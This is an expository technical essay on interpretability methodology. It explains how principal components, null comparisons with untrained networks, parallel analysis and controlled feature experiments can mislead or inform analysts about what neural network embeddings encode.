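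A simple example is a network that computes some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. In the training data, all the points $(x, y)$ lie on a complicated curve, but the network's calculations don't use any relation between $x$ and $y$. Its activations for those data will still lie on a curve, and an analyst who found that curve might think the network had learned it.

A dominant principal component can result from correlation between the inputs. Suppose an embedding copies two inputs, $x$ and $y$, where $y = x^3$ and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Their correlation is 0.92, so the first principal component of the standardised values is their sum and accounts for 96% of the variance. An analyst would report one dominant factor. If the same network received data in which $x$ and $y$ varied independently, the two components would have equal variance and neither would dominate.

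Unused structure can also come from the network's own calculations. Suppose a layer of ten units approximates $x^2$. Each unit computes a simple bent line, and the next layer takes one weighted sum of the ten, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space affects the output. The other directions are by-products, but they still vary with $x$, and some may correlate with it strongly. PCA can't distinguish them from the direction that matters, because that direction is determined by the next layer's weights, which PCA doesn't use.

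Several researchers see this as a reason for caution, not for abandoning the analysis. Some reply that interventions can separate structure the network uses from structure it doesn't. If changing a component has the expected effect on the output, the network probably uses it, and if the output doesn't change, the component was probably just a pattern in the data. Defenders of the original argument accept this as evidence but doubt that it is enough, because changing a direction that merely lies close to one the network uses will also affect the output. They add that if the later layers are needed to find the right directions, the embedding alone doesn't determine them.

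The second reply is that a description people can read has value even if it divides things differently from the network. Suppose an analyst finds "red square" as a single feature where the network handles colour and shape separately. The analyst still knows which concepts are present, which is far more than anyone could learn from a list of unlabelled numbers. This seems right for some purposes. Someone who wants to know whether an embedding reveals a child's migration background only needs to know whether the information is there, not whether the network uses it. But someone who wants to predict how the network will treat a child from a rich household with uneducated parents, a rare combination in the data, needs to know which of the two inputs the network responds to. They can't learn this from a component that blends the inputs because they usually go together.

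## Comparisons with noise, smooth data and untrained networks

A null comparison is the same analysis run on data or a network known to lack the structure in question. If the usual correlations and curves appear there too, they are not evidence of that structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example using the language model BERT with its trained weights replaced by random ones. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it, ran a PCA at each layer and correlated every component with whether the review was positive. Some of the correlations passed the usual 5% threshold, although the network had learned nothing. A correction for multiple tests would remove these. The paper describes a harder case, in which trained and untrained networks both produce a correlation too large to be chance.

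A single null comparison can't rule out every alternative explanation, because each null has some kinds of structure and lacks others. For example, shuffled numbers are a poor null for a curve that smoothness alone would produce, because shuffling removes the smoothness.

### Waves from data that do not oscillate

PCA often returns wave-shaped components from data in which nothing oscillates. Shinn (2023) called these components "phantom oscillations" in a paper on brain recordings and similar data. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that they arise when signals are smooth in time or space, or are shifted relative to one another.

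In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) demonstrates the effect of shifts on principal components. The code draws 50 random numbers and repeats each five times, which gives a jagged signal of 250 entries. It then makes 1,000 copies and shifts each by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the start. The principal components of these copies are sine and cosine waves.

This happens because all shifts are equally likely, so the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them. Let $c(m)$ be the covariance at distance $m$ around the ring. Multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave $\cos(\omega j)$ gives, at position $j$,

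$$\sum_m c(m)\cos(\omega (j+m)) = \Big[\sum_m c(m)\cos(\omega m)\Big]\cos(\omega j).$$

The two sides are equal because $c(m) = c(-m)$, and the waves for $m$ and $-m$ add up to $2\cos(\omega m)\cos(\omega j)$. The wave is therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, and the number in brackets is its eigenvalue. The same is true of every sine or cosine wave that completes a whole number of cycles around the ring.

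The components are therefore waves whatever the signal looks like, and the data determine only their order. In smooth data, nearby positions have high covariance, so slow waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first. If the positions lie on a line instead of a ring, the ends change the waves slightly, but the argument is much the same.

Park (2025), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that in physical models where every site is statistically alike, such as a grid of magnetic spins, each PCA eigenvalue is approximately the average squared strength of one wave in the data. PCA is then an indirect way of computing a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves. Physicists use PCA to detect phase transitions, and Park concludes that this can work only if the strongest wave happens to be related to the quantity that defines the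 transition.

For this reason, very different datasets can have the same principal components. Dyer and Kording also give an example without waves, in which a single cloud of points, a mixture of clouds and the outline of a dinosaur all have identical components.

In an embedding it is usually the inputs that have an order, not the coordinates. The argument still applies. Let $H$ be the table of centred embeddings and $a$ a component, so that $H^\top H a = \mu a$ for some number $\mu$. Multiplying both sides by $H$ gives

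$$HH^\top (Ha) = \mu\,(Ha).$$

The list of scores, $Ha$, is therefore an eigenvector of $HH^\top$, whose entries measure how similar each pair of inputs is. If similarity depends only on the distance between inputs, the scores form waves.

Suppose each month has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the months before and after it, and 0 with all others. After centring, the first two components are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year, and each explains 18.7% of the variance. The twelve months form a circle when these components are plotted against each other, although the example assumes only that neighbouring months are alike.

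### Random walks

A random walk is a sequence in which each point equals the last one plus a random step. It has no plan and no destination, but a PCA of a random walk in many dimensions gives smooth, regular curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk of $n$ steps in a much larger number of dimensions, component $k$ has

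$$\text{variance share} = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}, \qquad \text{score at step } t \;\propto\; \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

The score on component 1 moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The score on component 2 moves from one extreme to the other and back, and it traces a parabola when plotted against the score on component 1, because $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these predictions.

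The variance shares are surprisingly similar to those in the Dutch study:

| Component | Random walk | Dutch network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 6.0% |

This is presumably a coincidence, since the children do not form a sequence. But it means that a dominant first component followed by a steep fall is not, by itself, evidence that a few factors lie behind the data. Onatski and Wang (2021) give economists the same warning in *Spurious Factor Analysis*. They studied large sets of series that wander over time and have no common factors. A few components still accounted for nearly all the variation, and the standard criteria for counting factors wrongly indicated a few factors.

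A component can correlate strongly with an input variable even when the data are a random walk. The formula above gives a correlation of 0.99 (ignoring the sign) between the first component of a random walk and the step number. If the steps were years, an analyst would name the component "time", and anything that rose steadily over the period would correlate with it too. The second component has no correlation with the year but a correlation of 0.99 with distance from the middle of the period, and an analyst could easily invent a historical explanation for that pattern.

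Such curves have misled researchers in several fields. The blog post *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 2016 paper that reported puzzling loops in the path of a network's weights during training, and a 1994 book on human genetics that reported periodic effects. In *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author recalls making a similar mistake and seeing other such mistakes in plots of activations from layer to layer. In many networks, each layer adds an update to a running total, so random updates would form a random walk. In the plots, one component appeared to grow with depth and another to peak in the middle layers, the same pattern that a random walk produces.

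The comparison can also reveal real structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, at many points in training. Each component's share of the variance was generally close to what a random walk would produce, except that the first component's share was larger, especially towards the end of training. The curved plots were therefore not evidence of structure in the training, but the first component's larger share suggested that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction.

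### Months, years and places in language models

Words for times and places have an order, and their embeddings often form circles or arcs. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain these shapes by how often the words appear together. In text, this frequency, relative to how common each word is, depends mostly on the distance between two months or years. If the resulting similarity falls off as $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$, where $\Delta x$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls, the principal components are waves with amplitude

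$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k^2}}$$

for a wave of frequency $k$. Slow waves are the strongest, so the first two components place months on a circle and years on an open arc. Faster waves add ripples in the later components. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences of two month names, embeddings of 1,000 numbers still placed the months in the right order around the circle. Many other words are seasonal ("ski" appears more often with December than with August), and these were enough to recover the order.

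Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry and include a null comparison. They predicted the positions of the months on the first four components, rotated the prediction to fit the actual embeddings, and measured agreement by the cosine between predicted and actual positions. The average cosine was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. The shuffled value is well above zero because rotating one set of points to fit another produces some agreement even when the sets are unrelated. Comparing 0.96 with zero would therefore overstate the evidence, though the gap from 0.35 is still large.

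They also reanalysed language models in which the embeddings of stars and other celestial objects reflect their positions in the sky. Word counts from four old astronomy books, which total only 131,000 words and word pieces, gave a rougher version of the same arrangement (average cosine 0.55). Much of this geometry is therefore already in the text.

An arc, circle or spiral in a PCA plot therefore doesn't show that a network has learned an algorithm for dates or positions, since the shape may appear only because the network represents neighbouring inputs in similar ways. The network may still use the shape. Karkada and colleagues cite work in which language models use such circles for calculations like finding the month five months after November. Knowing where a shape came from doesn't establish whether later layers use it, and both require evidence beyond the plot.

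A curve can also mark real stages of a process. In a comment on the LessWrong post, a researcher argues that when a system develops in stages, the first component tends to act as a "developmental clock". The second component then turns at the midpoint of development, even if that is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter says this has held in a few systems but the proof is unfinished. Another commenter recalls a talk in which the turning point moved with the training setup and seemed to coincide with the start of overfitting, which a separate measurement confirmed. The separate measurement matters because a random walk whose step size changes also produces curves of a different shape.

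### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis compares the eigenvalues of a dataset with those of shuffled copies. John Horn proposed the approach in 1965, and the version most people now use shuffles each column separately, which keeps the values in each column but removes the relationships between columns. The analyst keeps the first component if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the first eigenvalues of the shuffled copies, then tests the second in the same way, and stops at the first failure. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) uses 19 shuffles by default and requires a component's eigenvalue to be larger than the corresponding eigenvalue in every shuffled copy.

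If two coordinates have the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on five inputs, their correlation is 0.8. The standardised eigenvalues are then 1.8 and 0.2, so the first component explains 90% of the variance. Shuffling the second coordinate's values once gives 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, which changes the correlation to −0.1 and lowers the first eigenvalue to 1.1. But 16 of the 120 possible orders (13%) give a first eigenvalue of at least 1.8, so the original component would not be significant at the usual 5% level, even though it explains 90% of the variance.

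The threshold approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows. For 16 unrelated coordinates and 100 inputs, the first eigenvalue of noise is typically about 1.8, or 11% of the variance. For 188,011 inputs, as in the Dutch study, it is about 1.02. The first two Dutch components have eigenvalues of about 10.8 and 2.5, well above this threshold. The third has an eigenvalue of 0.96, which is below it, although the component's correlation of 0.40 with special education cannot be due to chance in a sample of that size.

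The third component would fail because shuffling scrambles what the strong components contribute to each column but keeps the variance, which then counts as noise. Statisticians call this shadowing. Dobriban proves in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) that parallel analysis finds the large components when there are many columns relative to rows and each component involves many columns. With few columns and many rows, as in the Dutch data, parallel analysis tends to overestimate the noise and miss smaller components. In simulations with two real signals in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing hid the weaker signal only when the other was more than four times as strong.

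The usual remedy is to remove each component once it passes and compare only what remains. In the Dutch study, the first two components leave 16.9% of the variance, an average of 1.2% for each of the 14 remaining directions. The third component accounts for 6.0%, five times that average, so it would now pass. Dobriban and Owen developed a version of parallel analysis that includes this step. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), existing versions are still sensitive to large signals.

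Failing parallel analysis is a reason to doubt that a component stands out from noise, but the component may still carry information. When the noise in different coordinates is correlated, its eigenvalues spread out and no clean threshold separates noise from signal. A weak but real relationship can then appear as unusually large weights on a low-ranked component while the top components show nothing unusual.

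Passing a shuffle test doesn't prove that a component is meaningful either. A random walk would also pass, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that produces its curves. For a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the first component has 61% of the variance, but it would have well under 1% after shuffling. Shuffling therefore wouldn't provide the protection against random-walk curves that a commenter on the LessWrong post suggests. The better null for an ordered sequence is a set of simulated random walks of the same length and dimension.

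### Untrained networks, shuffled labels and raw inputs

An analyst can compare a trained network with a copy that has learned nothing, a null comparison that most sciences lack. The simplest such copy keeps the architecture and the inputs but replaces the trained weights with random ones. Much of the information in the inputs is still recoverable. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, decoded a simple input from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random weights mix the inputs together, but a regression can separate them again if the layer is wide enough.

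The untrained control would be especially useful for the Dutch graph network, because its architecture averages the records of classmates and neighbours even when the weights are random. An untrained network's embedding of a child would therefore still contain mixtures of parents' education, parents' income and neighbourhood averages. These variables are correlated, so a large component could easily correlate with all of them. The two networks whose first components matched that of the Dutch network were also trained, so we can't tell from their agreement how much of the pattern comes from training.

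A second control is to shuffle the outcomes among the children and train the network again. The inputs, the architecture and the share of graduates stay the same, but the inputs no longer contain any real information about who finishes university. If the first component still correlated at about −0.5 with household income, learning to predict university completion could not be the reason. The analyst should check how far the weights moved, because a network that finds no pattern may stay close to its random starting point, in which case the test repeats the untrained control.

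The third control runs the PCA on the network's inputs instead of its embedding. For the Dutch study, the inputs should include school and neighbourhood averages, because the network can compute these itself. If the first component of the inputs ranks the children in nearly the same order as the first component of the embedding, the embedding's component may be only a summary of the inputs. The work on months and stars is a version of this control, because it predicts the shapes from word counts alone.

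*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests further null comparisons. Resetting only one block of layers tests whether a result depends on what that block learned, and partly trained copies show when the result appears during training. The paper also lists random rotations of the embedding, but these don't affect an unstandardised PCA.

A match with any of these controls supports only a limited conclusion. For example, if income correlates equally with the first component before and after training, the correlation is no evidence that the network learned to represent income. The trained readout may still rely heavily on income, because the information was already available before training.

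### Recent tests on random language models

The largest recent tests of this kind use sparse autoencoders instead of PCA. A sparse autoencoder describes each embedding with a few units out of many thousands, and researchers name the units from the texts that activate them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports training sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomised copies. One copy used the weights from before training. Others used new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, and some of these kept the trained word embeddings. As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

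To score a unit, they asked another language model to describe what activated it, then tested whether the description could be used to identify the correct words in new examples. The noise control scored near chance, but in many settings, especially in the larger models, units from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. So a readable and fairly accurate name is not evidence that a network has learned the concept. The same doubt applies to components that people name by reading extreme examples, as Goyal and colleagues did with Reddit posts.

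Trained and random models did differ on one measure, the variety of words each unit responded to. In trained models, units in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random models most units even there responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve simple patterns already in the text and that standard scores don't measure how abstract a unit is. Random copies that kept the variance of the trained weights usually resembled the trained model more closely than the copy from before training did.

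Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, put the randomness in the analysis method instead. They used two trained language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values. These baselines scored nearly as well as the fully trained versions:

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
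| Interpretability of units | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts from a few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One baseline was only partly random. It let each direction move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above, so up to 36% of its squared length could adapt to the data. Some of the similarity in scores may therefore come from real learning.

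Their test on artificial data avoids this problem because they knew which features the data contained. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%.

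## Experiments on networks whose features are known

Nobody knows everything a real network computes, so nobody can say what a table of components leaves out. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem by designing the tasks themselves. They trained small networks to compute several features of each input, with a separate output for each feature. A network that is accurate on new inputs must be computing those features, so the researchers could check which of them appeared in the largest principal components.

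### One easy feature and one hard one

The simplest network receives 32 binary inputs (64 according to the paper's appendix) and gives two binary outputs. One output copies an input. The other is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining inputs are random noise that the network has to learn to ignore.

The first feature is easy because one input determines it. The second is hard because it depends on whether the total of four inputs is odd, so knowing any three of them doesn't help predict it. It has zero correlation with every input, and a linear regression on all of them would explain none of its variance, so the network has to compute it in non-linear steps.

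The network has four hidden layers, and the last produces an embedding of 64 numbers. The network computes its answer for each feature in the same way, by converting a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability. The features are statistically independent, and by the end of training the network has perfect accuracy on both in held-out data. An explanation of this network should therefore give them equal weight. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a perspective article on these experiments, report that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the embedding's variance and the hard feature for about 5%.

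### Variance explained by a feature

An analyst can calculate the explained variance of a component from the embeddings alone, without knowing what the component means. Lampinen and colleagues start from a known feature instead and calculate how much of the variance goes with it. They use linear regression to predict every coordinate of the embedding from the feature's value. If $\hat h_i$ is the predicted embedding of input $i$, the variance explained by feature $f$ is

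$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

For a yes-or-no feature, the prediction is simply the average embedding of all inputs with the same answer. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with the answer "yes" and $d$ the difference between the two average embeddings. Then

$$R_f^2 = \frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_p},$$

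where the denominator is the embedding's total variance, the sum of all its eigenvalues. A feature explains a lot of variance if its two groups lie far apart compared with the overall spread.

This measure is related to the usual table of components, because

$$R_f^2 = \sum_k \left(\text{explained variance of component } k\right) \times r(z_k, f)^2 .$$

A feature can therefore explain much of an embedding's variance only if it correlates with components that account for much of that variance. The same multiplication that gave about 19% of the Dutch embedding's variance for household income, through the first component, gives only about 1% for special education, through the third.

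A feature with a small share can still be easy to recover from the embedding, because the share measures only how well the feature predicts the embedding. The readout recovers the hard feature perfectly from the 64 numbers, even though the hard feature predicts those numbers poorly.

### How many components the hard feature needs

In a plot of the first two components, the test inputs form two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature makes no visible difference. An analyst who saw only this plot might conclude that the network only copies an input.

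The researchers also tested the network with only the largest components of the embedding. With two components, it still got the easy feature right every time, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In the plots, inputs with different answers for the hard feature already separate along the third component, so a visible split along one component doesn't mean that the component contains everything the readout needs.

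Adding easy features pushed the hard one further down:

| Easy features the network learns | Component on which the hard feature appears |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3rd |
| 2 | 4th |
| 3 | 5th |
| 4 | 6th |

An analyst who kept three components, as the Dutch team did, would have missed the hard feature if there were two or more easy ones. Lampinen and colleagues expect that in a network with tens or hundreds of features, the easy ones would completely hide some of the complex ones in any ordinary plot.

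The readout uses the hard feature, even though that feature accounts for only 5% of the variance. To test this, they added multiples of each feature's difference vector $d$ to the embeddings, or subtracted them. Changes along the easy feature's vector reversed the easy answer for every test input and left the hard answers alone. Changes along the hard feature's vector likewise reversed every hard answer, and affected the easy answers only when the changes were extremely large. Smaller changes were enough to reverse the hard answers, because the two groups of embeddings that differ in the hard feature lie closer together. The readout evidently makes up for this short distance by responding more strongly to it, much as a larger readout weight made up for a shrunken coordinate in the earlier ninefold example.

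Unequal variance also distorts comparisons between networks. A common method, representational similarity analysis, tests whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both networks. By this measure, a network that computes both features looks very similar to one that computes only the easy feature. Some networks trained only on hard features looked more similar to networks that compute easy features from the same inputs than to others trained on the same task. The first components of the three Dutch networks could therefore match because all three represent the same easy features strongly, and one can conclude little from the match about any harder features they compute.

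### Learning order and the many ways to compute a hard feature

Networks usually learn easy features first, so the gap in explained variance might come from the order of learning. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by varying the order. Training on the easy feature first changed little, since the network learns it first anyway. When they trained the network on the hard feature until it had mastered it, then added the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

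The learning curves show that when the network learned both features together, the easy feature's variance surprisingly kept growing long after the network had mastered it. It grew fastest while accuracy on the hard feature was improving most rapidly. Learning the hard feature therefore made the embedding look even more like that of a network with one simple task.

Another cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. For example, if a feature is 1 when exactly one of two inputs $X$ and $Y$ is 1, the network can compute "$X$ or $Y$" and "$X$ and $Y$", then subtract the second from the first. Or it can compute "$X$ without $Y$" and "$Y$ without $X$", then add them. These methods produce different intermediate quantities, and no linear map can turn one set into the other. In contrast, all the natural ways of representing a copied input are the same up to a linear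 map.

Intermediate quantities can take up most of the variance. Suppose an embedding computes the sum modulo 2 by counting. It has four coordinates, where $t_m$ is 1 if at least $m$ of the four inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The hard feature is then exactly

$$t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 .$$

If three inputs are 1, for example, this gives $1-1+1-0 = 1$. With all input patterns equally likely, an unstandardised PCA of these four coordinates gives the following results (ignoring signs):

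| Component | Explained variance | Correlation with the number of inputs that are 1 | Correlation with the hard feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 2 | 22.9% | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.23 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 0 | 0.77 |

The embedding's only purpose is to compute the hard feature, yet that feature explains just 14% of its variance ($0.229 \times 0.63^2 + 0.086 \times 0.77^2$). The largest component is uncorrelated with the hard feature, and the smallest has the highest correlation with it. An analyst would name the first component "how many inputs are on" and probably discard the fourth, although the readout can't recover the answer exactly without it.

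Lampinen and colleagues repeated their regression with each of the sixteen combinations of the four relevant inputs as a separate category. This credits the hard feature with any variance that depends only on those four inputs, however the network computes the feature. When the network had learned both features together, the gap in variance between them remained large. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the other. The order of learning and the variety of ways to compute the hard feature together account for most of the inequality in this network.

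Someone explaining a trained network cannot make either adjustment. Changing the order means training a new network, and using the sixteen categories requires knowing in advance which inputs the hidden feature depends on.

### Rare features, many-valued outputs and position

In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features. One of each kind had the value 1 in 50% of the examples, and the other had it in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, although the network reached perfect accuracy on all four. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features get more training updates, so the network learns them earlier.

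Some of this effect comes from how variance is calculated, as it did for special education in the Dutch sample. Even if the groups were equally far apart for both features, the factor $p(1-p)$ would give the common feature 2.8 times as much variance as the rare one.

Two more causes appeared in transformers, the type of network behind language models. These transformers had an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which gives the answers one at a time. One set read English sentences and answered questions about them. Just before the output, which noun filled a given role explained far more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. Whether the sentence was positive, neutral or negative explained more variance than whether it was in the present or past tense. Features with more possible values seem to explain more variance near the output, which is reasonable because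 each value needs its own output unit.

The order in which the decoder reported the features also affected how much variance each explained in its last layer. On 128 datasets of letter strings, with the features in random order, those reported earlier generally explained more. Order made little difference in the encoder. An analyst who compared the features in the decoder might therefore mistake the order in which they were reported for their order of importance.

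### Exceptions

Lampinen and colleagues found that a harder feature can have more variance than an easier one, so an analyst cannot correct for the bias by assuming that it always favours easy features. They trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape, with ten possibilities for each. Colour is the easiest, since a single pixel of the object reveals it. In ordinary convolutional networks, which detect local patterns and combine them layer by layer, colour had the most variance in the embedding. In residual networks, where each block of layers adds its result to a running total, shape had the most, although these networks also learned colour first and shape last.

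In the residual networks, that reversal disappeared when the image contained two other objects and each property had only two categories. Colour and texture then explained more variance than shape. Reducing the number of categories alone made shape's lead smaller but didn't remove it, so the extra objects probably mattered more.

The training method can also reverse the order. Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Without it, every optimiser (the rule that updates the weights) produced a clear gap in favour of the easy feature. With moderate dropout, several popular optimisers, including Adam, eventually produced a slight gap in favour of the hard feature, while plain stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad still favoured the easy one. The reversal came only at the end of training, after the network had learned the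 hard feature well. The transformers showed no reversal. Lampinen and colleagues expect large networks, which are rarely trained to full convergence, to resemble the earlier stages of training.

Among simple networks, the gaps were larger in deeper networks and in those with smaller starting weights, while width made little difference. These differences make it very hard to guess how far the variance of features in an unfamiliar network departs from their importance.

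### Computation that no component reveals

In a perspective article, Lampinen and colleagues apply these results to neuroscience, where researchers analyse recordings of brain activity in similar ways. They mainly argue that PCA, regression and similarity analysis all treat variance as a sign of importance. Researchers who rely on these methods may keep finding the signals that are strongest and easiest to interpret, and overlook others that matter just as much for behaviour.

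To show how far computation and representation can come apart, they use homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version needs only sums modulo 2. To hide a bit $a$, add a random bit $k$ and store the result. Whatever $a$ is, the stored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it has no correlation with $a$. Hide a second bit $b$ in the same way with another random bit $l$. Adding the two stored bits gives

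$$(a+k) + (b+l) = (a+b) + (k+l) \pmod 2,$$

which is the encrypted form of $a+b$, and anyone who knows $k$ and $l$ can read it. A machine that holds only the stored bits has computed the sum without having $a$, $b$ or the answer in readable form. A PCA of the stored bits would find equal variances and no correlation with either input.

This toy scheme can only add, but full homomorphic encryption can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications, and it keeps the result encrypted at every step. A system can therefore systematically use information that no standard analysis would detect in its internal state.

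The encryption example mainly shows that a network may be using an input even if an analyst finds no correlation, linear or otherwise, between that input and the embedding. It does not show that ordinary networks encrypt their embeddings. Lampinen and colleagues note that the encryption method is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical constraints may lead trained networks to use simpler formats. Braun and colleagues describe one such constraint. If a network's outputs must be robust to small random changes in its weights, the network has much less freedom in how it represents a task.

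Weighting all directions equally, regardless of their variance, would not solve the problem. As the perspective article notes, the two-output network needs at most two of its 64 directions to produce its outputs, so most of the weight would go to directions that don't affect the output.

Whether the unequal variance should be called a bias is debatable. The easy and hard features require different computations, and variance affects what later systems learn from an embedding, even if it is a poor guide to what the original network does. In one test, the researchers trained new classifiers on a finished embedding to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the new classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues accept that the word "bias" is open to question, but answer that the inferences people draw are biased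 in either case. They also stress that the features in the largest components did matter to the network's behaviour, though it is a mistake to assume that no other features did.

### Whether the tasks are too artificial

The effect isn't limited to features that depend on whether an odd number of four conditions hold. Lampinen and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of features of graded difficulty, and the variance broadly followed the difficulty. A critic could say that experiments with the odd-number feature reveal little about networks trained on real data, since university completion surely doesn't depend on such a feature. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defends sums modulo 2 as a stand-in for real problems in which a network has to pick out a few relevant inputs from many. It also reports that transformers have a stronger bias towards simple features than plain layered networks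 do, so strong that they have trouble learning complex but highly predictive features even with plenty of data.

A more serious objection is that the experiments make every feature equally important by design. In most real networks, many features contribute to one output, and the easy ones may be as important as their prominence suggests. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied 10,000 features in the image classifier ResNet-50. They called a feature complex if a linear method could decode it only from the later layers. Complex features tended to appear later in training (a correlation of nearly 0.5). Simple features contributed more to the network's decisions by the end of training, but not after the first pass through the data. The study measured contributions to the output, not shares of variance, so it doesn't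 test whether PCA would have found the important features. But its results make it plausible that in some real networks the easy features are both the most prominent and the most important.

Evidence from language models gives some support to the effect of prevalence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 25 kinds of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. For each kind, they tested whether a single linear map could approximate the model's steps from subject to answer well enough to guide edits to the subject's embedding that changed the answer. Success correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. Nearly perfect linear maps appeared once subjects and answers had occurred together more than roughly 1,000 times in a model with 7 billion weights,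 2,000 times in one with 6 billion and 4,000 times in one with 1 billion. The result concerns linearity rather than variance, but it matters for a table of correlations because that method is also linear and is therefore more likely to miss what the model learned from rare examples.

Tests on language models also show that variance can be a poor guide to importance, but often for a different reason. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions account for 90% of the variance in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Removing all variation along them, while keeping the average, barely worsened the model's predictions in the passage Quemy uses as an illustration. Unlike an easy feature that the model also needs, these directions seem to have almost no effect on the predictions.

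The finding doesn't hold everywhere. Quemy also kept only 32 directions of the last layer, chosen either by variance or by their effect on the output scores, and measured perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Model | All directions | 32 chosen by variance | 32 chosen by effect on the output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 29.3 | 269 | 236 |
| Pythia-70m | 50.4 | 276 | 285 |
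| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion weights) | 13.2 | 183 | 189 |

In Pythia and Qwen, choosing directions by variance was slightly better. Even in GPT-2 the difference is modest, presumably because the two useless directions are only two of the 32. But 32 directions were far too few in every case, since all six models that Quemy tested needed 70–90% of their directions to come within 5% of their normal perplexity. Three or ten components are therefore unlikely to summarise what a language model uses.

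How concentrated a model's representation looks can depend heavily on which layer is analyzed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the first component's share at each layer of Pythia-160M. The share starts at 5%, is above 90% from layer 3 to layer 7, and is 64% after the last layer. The model then rescales its embeddings before making a prediction, and the share drops to 6%, much as it fell when Lee rescaled the vectors from Gemma. In untrained copies the share never exceeds about 5%, so training produces the dominant component. The paper attributes such dominance to massive activations, which are enormous values in a few coordinates.

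*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when the top component at layer 12 of one large language model was removed, the model dropped its usual response format and answered directly. The component seems to have mostly governed presentation, though the evidence is a case study and is suggestive at best. It is the kind of result the small experiments would predict, in which a simple, common property of the text takes the first component and the reasoning behind the answer lies elsewhere.

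The largest principal components can be informative in large models. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences generated by a hidden process whose rules the researchers knew. They deliberately searched for the relevant quantities within the top principal components and found low-dimensional signals there. Changing these signals affected the models' predictions. They also found the same kind of information in earlier layers, but the later computation bypassed it.

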